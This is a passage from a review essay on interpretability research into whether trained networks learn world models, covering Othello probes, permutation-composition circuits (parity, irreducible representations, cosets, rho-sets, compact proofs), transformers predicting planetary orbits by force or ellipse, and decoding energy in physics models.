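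Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, use different evidence to defend the claim that language models learn the Othello board. They trained seven models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. They then compared the models' final-layer activations and found that a linear map could align one model's activations with another's, in some cases with up to 99% accuracy and without paired training examples. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than probing, because it doesn't require choosing labels for a probe.

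The close match between final layers is good evidence that different models arrive at a similar geometry, and plots of the activations show the spatial arrangement of the squares. But representing how the squares are arranged is different from representing where the discs are. Models that make the same predictions must also agree on the legal moves, and we would expect that agreement to appear in the final layer. The final layers could therefore match closely whether every model represents the full board or only a coarser summary.

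### Late in the game

If the network always computed moves from the board, the board should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. To test this, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer at which the probes get all 64 squares right for each position. They also applied the network's final output step to its intermediate activations to find the earliest layer at which its best guesses are exactly the legal moves. In the first half of the game, the correct board usually appeared first. From about move 30 the order began to reverse, and the correct moves appeared first more often as the game went on.

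Because a legal move doesn't depend on all 64 squares, they repeated the test with a looser standard of 90% of the squares, and also with only the squares that make the legal moves playable. They found the same reversal in both cases. They suggest that simpler cues are enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. A rule such as "empty and surrounded by my discs" may then often give the right answer.

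The board still affects the output in these positions. When Nanda and colleagues edited squares after move 30, errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11, almost as low as across the whole game. They offer two explanations. The network may run several circuits side by side, or its early layers may make a rough prediction that later layers correct using the board.

Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits worked less well late in the game and suspected that the network then relies on surface statistics. Their result conflicts less with Nanda and colleagues' than it seems to, because they edited one layer at a time and Nanda and colleagues edited all of them. Nanda and colleagues found that an edit has to cover enough layers to change the prediction, possibly because information from the unedited layers gets through.

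The probes also lose accuracy towards the end of the game. The network may stop computing an exact board because it has an easier route to the legal moves, or it may rely on the easier route because it can't keep the board exact. Nanda and colleagues leave the question open. The inductive bias results don't settle it either, because Vafa and colleagues ran the Othello test on ten-move openings, all of them reorderings that end on the same board. This avoids a problem with random samples, in which two sequences almost never share a board unless they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by detecting reorderings. But the test for merging boards therefore covers only the opening, while the evidence for a shortcut past the board begins around move 30.

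## Composing permutations: one network, several accounts of its variables

In Othello, it is hard to list which boards a network could confuse without performing worse. A simpler task is to track a few objects through repeated reorderings, where the list of possible states is short. Some networks trained on this task compute a coarse summary of the order in their early layers and the order itself only later. Three research teams studied the same kind of small network on a version with just two reorderings, and each described the network's variables differently.

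### Permutations and parity

A permutation is a reordering of a list. Three objects have six permutations: 123 (no change), 231, 312, 213, 132 and 321. Five objects have 120. Composing two permutations means applying one and then the other, which always gives another permutation. The order usually matters: swapping the first two objects and then the last two turns 123 into 231, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives 312.

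You can build any permutation from swaps of two objects. The number of swaps can vary, because you can always swap two objects and then swap them back, but for a given permutation it is either always even or always odd, which is called the permutation's parity. With three objects, 123, 231 and 312 are even, and 213, 132 and 321 are odd. Parity is therefore a coarsening that merges the six permutations into two groups of three. It is also much easier to track than the order itself, because to get the parity of a long series you only need to count the odd permutations in it, wherever they occur.

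Suppose a layer holds only the parity of the current order. A probe for the full order can narrow the six possibilities to three but no further, so its accuracy is 1/3, against a chance level of 1/6. A parity probe on the same layer scores 100%.

A score of 1/3 on the full-order probe could come from a layer that holds only parity or from one with a noisy record of the order. The parity probe can distinguish them. If a layer holds the correct order one time in five and a random order otherwise, the full-order probe scores 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/6 = 1/3, but the parity probe scores only 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/2 = 60%. With five objects, the full-order score is even easier to misread. If a layer holds only parity, but holds it perfectly, the full-order probe scores 1/60 against a chance level of 1/120, which looks like failure.

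The opposite can also happen. Suppose a layer places the six orders at the corners of a regular hexagon, with even and odd orders alternating. A linear probe can identify every order, because each corner lies furthest out in some direction. But no straight line separates the even corners from the odd ones, so a linear parity probe gets at most four of the six right, even though the order determines the parity.

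### Two ways to follow a long series of shuffles

Both patterns occur in trained networks. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on a million sequences of 100 permutations of either three or five objects. After each permutation, the network had to output the current order. Most of the experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. The team described four algorithms that could solve the task, worked out what probes and interventions should show for each, and found evidence for two of them.

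They call one the associative algorithm. It works because you can group a series of permutations in any way, as long as you keep their order. The first layer combines each permutation with the one before it, the next combines those pairs into fours, and the next the fours into eights. Layer l then holds the product of the latest 2^l permutations, so a series of 100 takes seven layers. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) show that a two-layer network needs a width that grows exponentially with the length of the series, while deeper networks can avoid this by combining neighbours in parallel.

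The parity-associative algorithm computes the parity of the whole series in the early layers, then works out the rest of the order by the same pairwise grouping. With three objects, this second step finds which of three pairs the order belongs to, where each pair contains one even and one odd order.

Parity probes distinguish the two algorithms more easily than probes for the full order, whose accuracy rises roughly exponentially with depth in both. A linear probe decodes parity from early layers of the parity-associative networks. In the associative networks, it decodes parity only at the last layer or not at all, although a linear probe for the full order succeeds there. At about the second layer of the parity-associative networks for three objects, the full-order probe assigns the correct order a probability of 1/3 on average, as expected if that layer held only parity.

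To test whether the networks use parity, Li and colleagues made interchange interventions between two series that differed only in the first permutation, overwriting the first t positions at a chosen layer. When the two final orders had the same parity, both kinds of network behaved alike. At deeper layers, the team had to overwrite more positions to change the answer.

When the final parities differed, overwriting the earlier positions in the parity-associative networks from around layers 3 to 5 onwards left the answer's parity unchanged, though it could still shift the rest of the answer towards the other series. The final position had evidently already collected the parity, while it was still receiving the rest from elsewhere. This is much stronger evidence than the probe gives, because the output takes its parity from one run and the rest from the other.

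The attention heads fit this explanation. In a parity-associative network for three objects, one head attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones at 90% of the lengths tested. No head in the associative network did so at more than 3% of lengths. The parity-associative networks also learned in two stages, first getting parity right across all 100 steps and only then getting the order right.

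Which algorithm a network learns depends on details that have nothing to do with the task. Changing only the order of the training data could change which one it learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly, while Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity-associative one if not. Training a network on parity first made it more likely to learn the parity-associative algorithm. So parity is the right variable for some networks trained on this task but not for others, and a researcher who assumed that it applied to another network with the same accuracy could easily be wrong.

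Even within the parity-associative group, the variable other than parity differs between networks. In networks for three objects, the late activations form a triangular prism, with parity along its length and a pair of orders at each corner of the triangle. Which orders are paired depends on the network. In one pairing, 123 goes with 213, 312 with 132 and 231 with 321, so the two orders in a pair have the same last digit.

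Li and colleagues say that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses a given algorithm. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that, in experiments with permutations of five objects, transformers appeared to learn largely separate solutions for each length of series. A single algorithm may therefore be too simple a description. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues' networks failed abruptly on series much longer than those they were trained on.

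### Irreducible representations

The dispute about smaller networks is over what a network computes when it composes just two permutations. The permutations of five objects form a group, a set of operations in which composing any two gives another in the set and each can be undone. The network takes two of the 120 permutations as input, has one hidden layer, and outputs a score for each possible result. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explained such networks in terms of irreducible representations.

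A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the composed permutation. It is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller, independent representations. The permutations of three objects have three irreducible representations. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every permutation. The sign representation assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones, so it is the same as parity. The third comes from placing the three objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each permutation is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which can be written as a 2×2 matrix.

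Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network does the following, where ρ(a) is the matrix for permutation a:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab), the matrix for the composed permutation.
3. For each candidate answer c, multiply by the matrix that undoes c, and take the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) as the score.

If c is correct, undoing it leaves the identity matrix, which has a trace of 2 for the triangle. A wrong c leaves either a reflection, with a trace of 0, or a rotation by a third of a turn, with a trace of −1, so the correct answer gets the highest score. Adding the sign representation raises the correct answer's score to 3 and gives wrong answers 0 if they have the right parity and −1 otherwise.

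With five objects, their main network appeared to use two representations, sign and a four-dimensional one called "standard". Its output scores had a correlation of 0.509 with the traces for sign and 0.767 with those for standard, and the two sets of traces together explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Almost all the variation in the input weights also lay within the two representations. Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched the standard matrix for ab raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the sign part raised it only to 0.0009, so the network uses parity but still performs well without it.

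### Cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. They looked at the values each neuron receives from the two inputs before it applies its nonlinearity. Across the 120 permutations, these values usually took only a few levels, and all permutations in the same coset had the same level.

Cosets are built from a subgroup, a set of permutations that is itself a group. With three objects, 123 and 213 form a subgroup, because applying 213 twice restores the original order. Composing both with a permutation outside the subgroup gives a different pair. There are three pairs in all, including the original, and these are the cosets. Depending on which side you compose on, the two members of each pair share either their last digit, like the pairs in the prism above, or the position of the digit 3.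 The three even permutations also form a subgroup, whose cosets are the even and the odd permutations. Parity is therefore a coset variable as well as an irreducible representation, and neither side disputes that the networks compute it.

One of the other neurons might test whether two shuffles together carry the first object to the fifth place. The first shuffle carries that object to some place k, and the second carries whatever is in some place m to the fifth place. The object therefore ends up in the fifth place exactly when k = m. To test this, the neuron uses a different number for each place, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and subtracts the number for m from the number for k. The result is zero only if k = m.

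The neuron's nonlinearity, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero, so a positive output rules out the fifth place but an output of zero doesn't confirm it. Another neuron with the signs reversed detects the cases this one misses. There are 25 such questions, one for each pairing of an object with a place, and their answers together identify the permutation without multiplying any matrices.

Over 99.2% of the neurons in Stander and colleagues' 228 networks for five or six objects showed some concentration on cosets. When the team deleted the neurons that didn't, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks for five objects. To test the cancellation directly, they reversed the sign of one input's contribution, which cut accuracy to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which also responds to negative totals, kept accuracy at 100% and lowered the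 loss. They point out that the matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

### Why the earlier tests fitted both accounts

Counting cosets gives the same output scores as multiplying matrices, so the scores don't favor the matrix account. For the standard representation, the trace in step 3 equals the number of objects that c and ab send to the same place, minus one. With three objects, the correct answer agrees with ab on all three, a wrong answer one swap away agrees on one, and the other two wrong answers agree on none. Subtracting one gives 2, 0 and −1, the traces for the triangle. Chughtai and colleagues could therefore have found the same correlation in a network that only counts agreements. The weights don't distinguish the accounts either, because a function that is constant on cosets is built from particular irreducible representations.

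Stander and colleagues' interventions have a similar weakness. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated them on a network where the coset explanation could not be true and got results in the same direction. Reversing one input's sign will break many possible mechanisms, so the resulting failure is only weak evidence for cosets. The deletions are also weak evidence, because every network Wu and colleagues examined had both the coset pattern and the representation pattern.

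Each account also left part of the computation unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues did not show how ReLU neurons carry out the matrix multiplication. The coset account specifies when a neuron's total should be zero but not how large it should be otherwise, and the network would perform badly if many wrong answers produced totals near zero. The coset account also doesn't explain why each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, since functions that are constant on cosets usually mix several.

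### Corners of a triangle

Wu and colleagues found a description that includes both patterns. Go back to the triangle and choose one corner, b. Let a permutation g move it, and measure how far the result lies along a fixed direction a:

weight(g) = aᵀ ρ(g) b

This is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g), so it belongs to one irreducible representation. Because b can only land on one of three corners, the weight also takes at most three values, and the permutations that send b to the same corner form a coset. For five objects, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues prove that any weight with both patterns must have this form, for some set of points that the matrices only shuffle among themselves. They call such a set a ρ-set.

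For single weights, then, asking whether the network uses representations or cosets is a bit like asking whether a circle is round or has constant curvature. The new part is how the neurons work together. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of corners b and b′, all reading along the same direction a. For inputs x and y, the score for a candidate z is

−Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′ · ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)]

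where the sum runs over all the pairs. The expression x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the permutation that changes nothing exactly when z is correct. The inputs have no other effect on the score.

For example, if the three corners have readings of 1, 0 and −1 along a, the formula gives the correct answer a score of 2 and the five wrong answers scores of 0.5, 0.5, −1, −1 and −1. Across the six candidates, these scores have a correlation of 0.89 with the traces 2, 0, 0, 0, −1 and −1, although this circuit never computes the full matrix product. A high correlation in the output therefore doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

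The description also explains a puzzle from the 2023 work on representations, where networks learned the standard representation much more often than another of the same dimension, which combines it with the sign representation. The smallest ρ-set has five points for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

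Wu and colleagues then needed a test that would not pass every plausible account. They used an approach from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which an explanation has to help prove that the network is accurate. The proof works like this:

1. Use the explanation and the network's weights to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
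2. Calculate the margin by which the idealised network prefers the correct answer on each pair of inputs.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than that limit. The real network must get all of these right.

A false explanation produces an idealised network far from the real one, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy but does not make the guarantee false. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would also prove its accuracy without an explanation, so an explanation is useful only if it makes the proof faster. The ρ-set account does this because its idealised network has the same margin for every pair of inputs, so a single run finds it.

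Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. Checking every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and showed a mean accuracy of 100%. The ρ-set proof took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. Its mean guarantee was 50.4%, because it guaranteed nothing for roughly half of them. The coset proof guaranteed 0% for every network.

The high guarantees are strong evidence that the ρ-set account describes those networks, since the proof compares actual weights and not just a few selected behaviours. The zeros are harder to interpret, because a zero can mean that the explanation is false, that it is incomplete, or that nobody has found a good way to turn it into a proof. Wherever the coset account didn't specify something, the proof had to assume the worst case, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of these assumptions may have been too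 pessimistic.

They could often find the reason their own account failed. In 45 networks, either the direction *a* varied between neurons that should have shared it, or some pairs of corners had no neuron. These networks still compose permutations correctly and show both the coset and the representation patterns. But they don't combine the patterns in the way the account requires, so the mechanism in nearly half the sample remains unexplained.

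### Work since the unified account

A theorem supports part of the unified description. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed how two-layer networks learn to compose the elements of any finite group. They proved that training from a random start almost surely drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, and that the neuron's weights take a rank-one form, which for permutations is the aᵀρ(g)b above.

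But the theorem doesn't require b to be a corner, so it doesn't predict cosets. It covers networks that square their inputs instead of applying ReLU and that see every pair during training. It explains why representations appear in the weights, which both sides had already observed, but not why the levels are so discrete in the ReLU networks.

A better way to distinguish between the original accounts is to use a group with no useful cosets, such as addition on a clock with 113 hours. Because 113 is prime, the only subgroups are the whole group and the single element 0, so the cosets either put all the numbers together or leave each one by itself. Chughtai and colleagues also trained networks on this group and found the expected representations, which are rotations of a circle. Exact cosets therefore cannot be the general explanation for how networks learn group operations, though they may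 be part of the explanation for permutations.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, try to preserve the coset idea by loosening it. On a clock with six hours, the exact cosets include {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}, and a neuron can respond identically to both members of a pair. On a clock with a prime number of hours, a neuron instead responds to a run of numbers that are close together when counted in steps of the right size, and responds more strongly to those near the middle. They call such a run an approximate coset and show that the concept covers several mechanisms that earlier researchers had considered distinct.

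Researchers have not settled the original dispute. McCracken and colleagues write that the coset results refuted the claim that networks universally use the matrix algorithm, but *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) starts from that algorithm and extends it to kinds of multiplication that don't form a group. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets also describe the networks that compose permutations, but this is still untested.

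## Planetary orbits: force or the shape of the ellipse

There is more than one correct way to predict a planet's path. You can calculate the sun's pull at each moment and use Newton's laws to update the planet's motion, or you can fit an ellipse to its positions so far and continue along it. Kepler could do the latter decades before anyone had a law of gravity. In 2025, a research team looked for the force in a transformer trained on orbits, didn't find it, and counted that against the model. In 2026, another team trained similar networks and found the ellipse instead. They did find the force in a network that could see only the two latest positions.

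### A search for the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. Half the training sequences listed the bodies' positions every week, and the other half listed them every six months. Each coordinate was sorted into one of 7,000 bins, so a transformer with 109 million parameters could predict the next position the way a language model predicts the next word. The training set contained 20 billion tokens.

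The model predicts positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error is about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet doesn't move.

By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model with a grasp of Newtonian mechanics should learn to output this force from a few examples. They fine-tuned the transformer on the true force vectors for 1% of the observations of the eight planets in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

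They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force across 10,000 simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that reproduces the predictions. The regression produced a different formula for each of five samples, which they call galaxies, and all five were wrong, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the regression recovered Newton's law in all five samples. The inductive bias probe from the Othello experiments also gave a poor result when they used these Newtonian quantities as the state.

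Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. However, each sample is 1,000 points drawn at random from the predictions of a single fine-tuned network, so the same function produced all of them. More likely, no short formula in m₁, m₂ and r fits the predictions, and the search returns whichever formula happens to suit each draw. Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. Of those three, one depends only on m₁ and another only on m₂. Because no planet in the data has more than a thousandth of the sun's mass, the first is practically constant if m₁ is the planet's mass, and the second is practically constant if m₂ is.

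The size of the force is also a difficult target because it is proportional to the planet's mass, which hardly affects the orbit. Positions therefore carry almost no information about the mass, which varies by a factor of 10,000 across planets. In Garg's terms, the ceiling from positions alone is low. The comparison model didn't have this problem because it received the masses directly. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated for the transformer's lack of masses by giving it the true force at two time steps in every test system, which is enough to determine the missing constant.

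Two of the paper's other tests avoid the problem. In the solar system test, the forces were rescaled so that each planet's largest force was 1, which removes the masses. In the other, a transformer was trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion of both bodies does reveal the masses. The symbolic regression then returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which falls with distance, as it should, but is still wrong. So it does seem hard to extract the force from these models with a little fine-tuning. These tests don't show what the models use to predict positions so well.

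### What stays fixed along an orbit

An ellipse has a longest and a shortest diameter. Half the longest is the semi-major axis, a, and half the shortest is the semi-minor axis, b. The sun is at a focus, a point on the long axis at a distance ae from the centre. Here e is the eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 as the ellipse gets longer and thinner. The two semi-axes are related by b = a√(1 − e²).

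The axes give the size and shape of the orbit but not its orientation. For that, physicists use the Laplace-Runge-Lenz vector, which points from the sun towards the planet's closest approach. Scaled so that its length equals the eccentricity, it is

A = (v × h) / GM − r̂

where v is the planet's velocity, M is the sun's mass and r̂ is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the sun to the planet. The vector h is the planet's angular momentum per unit of mass, and it points straight out of the orbital plane. For a planet moving anticlockwise, v × h is the velocity turned clockwise by a right angle and multiplied by the length of h.

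All these quantities stay constant as the planet moves. Gravity pulls along the line to the sun, so it cannot change the planet's angular momentum, and the planet's total energy is also constant. If E and h are the energy and angular momentum per unit of mass, the semi-major axis is a = −GM/2E and the semi-minor axis is b = h√(a/GM), so neither axis can change.

The vector A is the difference between (v × h)/GM and r̂. When the planet turns through a small angle Δθ around the sun in a short time Δt, r̂ changes by Δθ. Gravity changes the velocity by GMΔt/r², and h equals r²Δθ/Δt, so the r² cancels and (v × h)/GM also changes by Δθ. Both changes point the same way, so A stays the same. *A simple geometric proof of Kepler's first Law* (2026) gives another proof, based on an explicit formula for the velocity.

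The force, however, depends on the planet's position. In units where GM = 1, suppose a planet of mass 1 passes its closest point to the sun, at distance 1, with a speed of 1.2. Then h = 1.2 and E = 1.2²/2 − 1 = −0.28, so a = 1/0.56 ≈ 1.79. At the closest point, A = (1.44, 0) − (1, 0) = (0.44, 0), so the eccentricity is 0.44 and b ≈ 1.60. The table covers half an orbit, with the sun at (0, 0).

| Point on the orbit | Position | Speed | Force | a | b | A |
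|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the sun | (1.00, 0) | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.79 | 1.60 | (0.44, 0) |
| End of the short axis | (−0.79, 1.60) | 0.75 | 0.31 | 1.79 | 1.60 | (0.44, 0) |
| Farthest from the sun | (−2.57, 0) | 0.47 | 0.15 | 1.79 | 1.60 | (0.44, 0) |

The force falls to about 15% of its initial value and reverses direction, while the last three columns don't change. The ellipse is therefore invariant over time.

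To predict the planet's next position, a network that continues the ellipse needs the ellipse's shape, the planet's place on it, the direction of motion and the strength of the sun's pull, which sets the planet's pace. A network that calculates forces needs the planet's position, its velocity and the strength of the pull. Each set of quantities determines the other, so the two methods start from the same information in different forms.

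### Two positions or a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated what a transformer needs to learn the Newtonian method. They first dealt with two other problems, one of which was the original model's use of bins to represent position. A transformer starts with no information about which bins are neighbours, so it has to learn the layout of space from the data. They found that the original model had learned this layout poorly, with an R² of about 0.86. They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and trained their networks to minimise the squared error of the predicted position.

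The other problem was that small errors build up when a network continues an orbit from its own predictions, and the planet can end up in the sun or fly off to infinity. Liu and colleagues added random noise to past positions during training so the network learned to correct for such errors.

They then varied the context length, the number of past positions available to the network, and trained linear probes for both kinds of variable. These are the approximate R² values, taking the best-scoring place in the network for each quantity:

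| Context length | Ellipse (a, b and A) | Force (size and components) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| 2 positions | 0.9 | 0.999 |

Between those lengths, the scores for the ellipse rose steadily as the context grew, and those for the force fell. The task stayed the same, so context length evidently influences which variable a linear probe can read.

It is easy to see why a short context favours the force. If the time step Δt is short, Newton's second law gives approximately

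next position = 2 × current position − previous position + (force / mass) × Δt²

The first two terms continue the path in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse by averaging over a long stretch of orbit, but it has enough information to apply this formula if the strength of the sun's pull is the same in every system.

The formula also makes the score of 0.999 less informative than it looks. Rearranged, it gives the force as a weighted sum of the previous, current and next positions. A linear probe will therefore recover the force from any network that predicts the next position accurately and still encodes the other two linearly near its output, regardless of how the network made the prediction.

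With a long context, the ellipse is the better variable for the task Liu and colleagues set, because the positions are noisy. The formula doubles any error in the current position and adds the error in the previous one. If each coordinate has an independent random error of 0.1, the prediction has an error of about 0.22 before the force is included. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages most of this out. Liu and colleagues found that networks with longer contexts predicted more accurately, which they attribute to robustness to noise.

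### Does the network use the ellipse?

Liu and colleagues describe the long-context network as fitting an ellipse and continuing it. Their evidence is that probes can decode the ellipse, but they didn't change the decoded ellipse inside the network to see whether the predicted path changed with it. In an earlier study, *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark developed four criteria for deciding whether a transformer uses a particular method, with a simple oscillator as the test case.

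*The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) reports that energy, which fixes the semi-major axis, could be decoded with an R² of 0.80 from a network trained on Kepler's problem, but overwriting it had no systematic effect on the next predicted state. The network received the planet's full state as input, so the ellipse was less necessary for prediction than it would be for a network given only noisy positions.

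An interchange intervention could directly test how the long-context network makes its predictions. Researchers would run the network on two different orbits that pass close to the same point, and copy the part of the activation that encodes the ellipse from the first run into the second. If the network continues ellipses, its prediction in the second run should turn onto the first orbit. If it calculates the force from the latest positions, the prediction should stay roughly where it was.

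The lower scores in the table also need careful interpretation, because 0.9 is still fairly high. Most planets stay at a fairly similar distance from their star throughout their orbits, so the current distance is a good estimate of the semi-major axis. For Vafa and colleagues' mix of orbits, distance alone would predict the semi-major axis with an R² of about 0.87. A network that calculates forces has to work out the distance anyway, so a score near 0.9 wouldn't show that it had computed anything about the ellipse. This explanation doesn't work for the vector A, because distance gives no information about the direction of closest approach.

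The force has the opposite problem, because a linear probe can miss it even when all the information is there. If the strength of the sun's pull is fixed, the force depends only on the planet's position. On a circular orbit, the force is the position vector reversed and rescaled, so a linear probe could read it perfectly from the coordinates. But on the worked orbit above, the best weighted sum of the coordinates gives an R² of only about 0.62 for each component of the force, averaged over time. A flexible enough nonlinear probe could recover the force exactly from the same two coordinates. The long-context network's score of 0.9 therefore means only that the force isn't fully available in linear form, not that it is absent.

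### The original model

None of this establishes which variable Vafa and colleagues' transformer used. Liu discusses their result in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a post about the 2026 study, and then writes that "the transformer is learning a Keplerian world model". Liu also admits that the post leaves out the details of tokenization, which matter here. Unlike the original model, the networks in which the ellipse was decodable had continuous coordinates, a different training loss, noisy inputs and a single time interval. If the original model lacks a good linear map of positions, linear probes for an ellipse or a force would be hard to interpret.

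The training data gives some reason to expect an ellipse-like method in the original model. The mass of the star varies, so two positions aren't enough to work out the pull. Half of the sequences also have six months between observations, and a planet like Mercury goes around the sun about twice in that time. A single force calculation at the start of the interval wouldn't help predict where the planet ends up, but someone who knew the ellipse and the period could calculate its position directly. These are reasons to look for the ellipse in the model, but they don't show that it is there.

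### Whether the ellipse is a shortcoming

Both teams treat accurate prediction without the governing law as a shortcoming. Vafa points out in MIT's article on the 2025 study, *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, that Kepler's and Newton's models worked equally well on one task, but Newton's ideas carried over to new ones. Liu and colleagues call the Newtonian model "the veridical world model" in their abstract, and in their summary for general readers they describe the alternative as a strategy that "does not reflect the true physical mechanism".

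Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) repeat the criticism in *From Observation to Insight*, calling the orbit experiments the "starkest example of the prediction-explanation gap". They use the experiments to argue that researchers can't expect to extract physical mechanisms from a trained model if nothing in its training encouraged it to learn them.

The argument about new tasks is good. A planet follows a fixed ellipse only as long as nothing besides its star pulls on it noticeably. If there is a third body of similar mass, the path can become chaotic, but you can still calculate the forces and add them up. A model built around ellipses would have to learn the new paths from scratch, so anyone who wants a model to discover physics has good reason to be disappointed by it.

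But the training data contained no such cases. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on one another. They generated each path by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at a chosen time, so their program didn't need to calculate the force at each step. Newton's force calculation and Kepler's ellipse give the same next position in every training sequence, so training can't favour one for being more accurate. Which one a network learns then depends on factors such as context length, noise and how easily the network can compute each.

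Yuan and Liu (2026; a different Liu) study this problem in general in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*. Suppose an object circles a centre at distance 1 and speed 1. The force on it could be inverse-square gravity or a spring-like pull that grows with distance, and even a perfect recording of any length would fit both. To tell them apart, you have to change the experiment. An object released from rest at distance 2 starts to accelerate inwards at 1/4 under gravity and at 2 under the spring.

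The orbits in the 2025 experiment are varied enough to rule out a spring-like force, which would put the sun at the centre of each ellipse instead of at a focus. But they can't distinguish the Newtonian method from the Keplerian one, because a single planet orbiting a star under Newton's law follows an ellipse. Adding a heavy second planet or pushing the planet partway through its orbit could distinguish them. After a push, a network that calculates forces could continue from the latest positions, while one that had fitted an ellipse to the whole history would at first predict the wrong path.

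Liu is more sympathetic to the ellipse in the post than in the paper. In the post, Liu compares the long-context network to a person who can predict a ball's flight by extending its curve, without solving Newton's equations, and concludes that "world models are not unique". If we want the network to learn Newton's version, Liu suggests training it on more varied tasks, including chaotic ones where the geometric method fails. Such training would favor the force, which training on planetary orbits alone does not.

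Philosophers have defended similar positions. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that an internal model doesn't have to mirror the underlying dynamics of its target, as long as it systematically tracks some real structure in that target. Freeborn compared two systems trained on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky over time. The other had an elliptical orbit built in and learned an eccentricity of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687 days.

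Freeborn thinks the second system plausibly has a genuine but limited understanding, but concedes that much of Kepler's insight was already in its design. The networks with a context of 100 positions are a useful addition to this example because nobody built an ellipse into them. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) makes the related point that a few numbers describing an orbit can compress a thick book of coordinates, and that Newton's laws then explain why those numbers work and extend the account to moons and comets.

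The ellipse is a legitimate variable for predicting the path of one planet around one star. It stays constant, takes only a few numbers to describe and, together with the planet's current position and speed, determines every later position. A network that uses it has not failed at the task it was trained on. Calling the missing force a defect would be fair if the developers had wanted a model that also works for three bodies, but then they should have trained or tested it on three bodies.

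Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that having to specify a world model in advance limits their method's use for finding out which representation a model really uses. This limitation matters more for orbits than for Othello, where relabelling the discs doesn't affect the inductive bias probe. For orbits, they fine-tuned the model on weighted sums of Newtonian quantities such as relative position and velocity. The semi-major axis is not a weighted sum of those quantities, so a model organised around ellipses could score badly even though its variables carry the same information. They could run the same tests with the ellipse as the target, to see whether the original model needs fewer examples to learn to output the semi-major axis or the direction of closest approach than to learn to output the force.

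## Energy in physics models: decodable but often unused

Energy stays constant in any system without friction, such as a planet in orbit. A probe can read such a quantity from a network's activations even when the network hardly uses it to make predictions. Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, had the language model Qwen3-14B continue the paths of three masses joined by springs. They found activations that correlate with the system's energy and concluded that these contribute to the forecasts, but did not test this by overwriting those activations. Liao and Cao ran that test on networks trained to predict physical systems and found that overwriting the energy hardly affected the predictions.

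### Overwriting the energy of a pendulum

Their main example is a small network that receives a pendulum's angle θ and angular velocity ω and predicts both one short time step later. With a mass and length of 1, the pendulum's energy is

E = ½ω² − g cos θ

where g is the strength of gravity. The test works like this:

1. Freeze the trained network and fit a linear probe to find a direction for energy.
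2. Pick two states of the pendulum, a base and a donor, and make an interchange intervention on that direction alone, copying the donor's component into the base run.
3. Record how much the one-step prediction changed (Δg).
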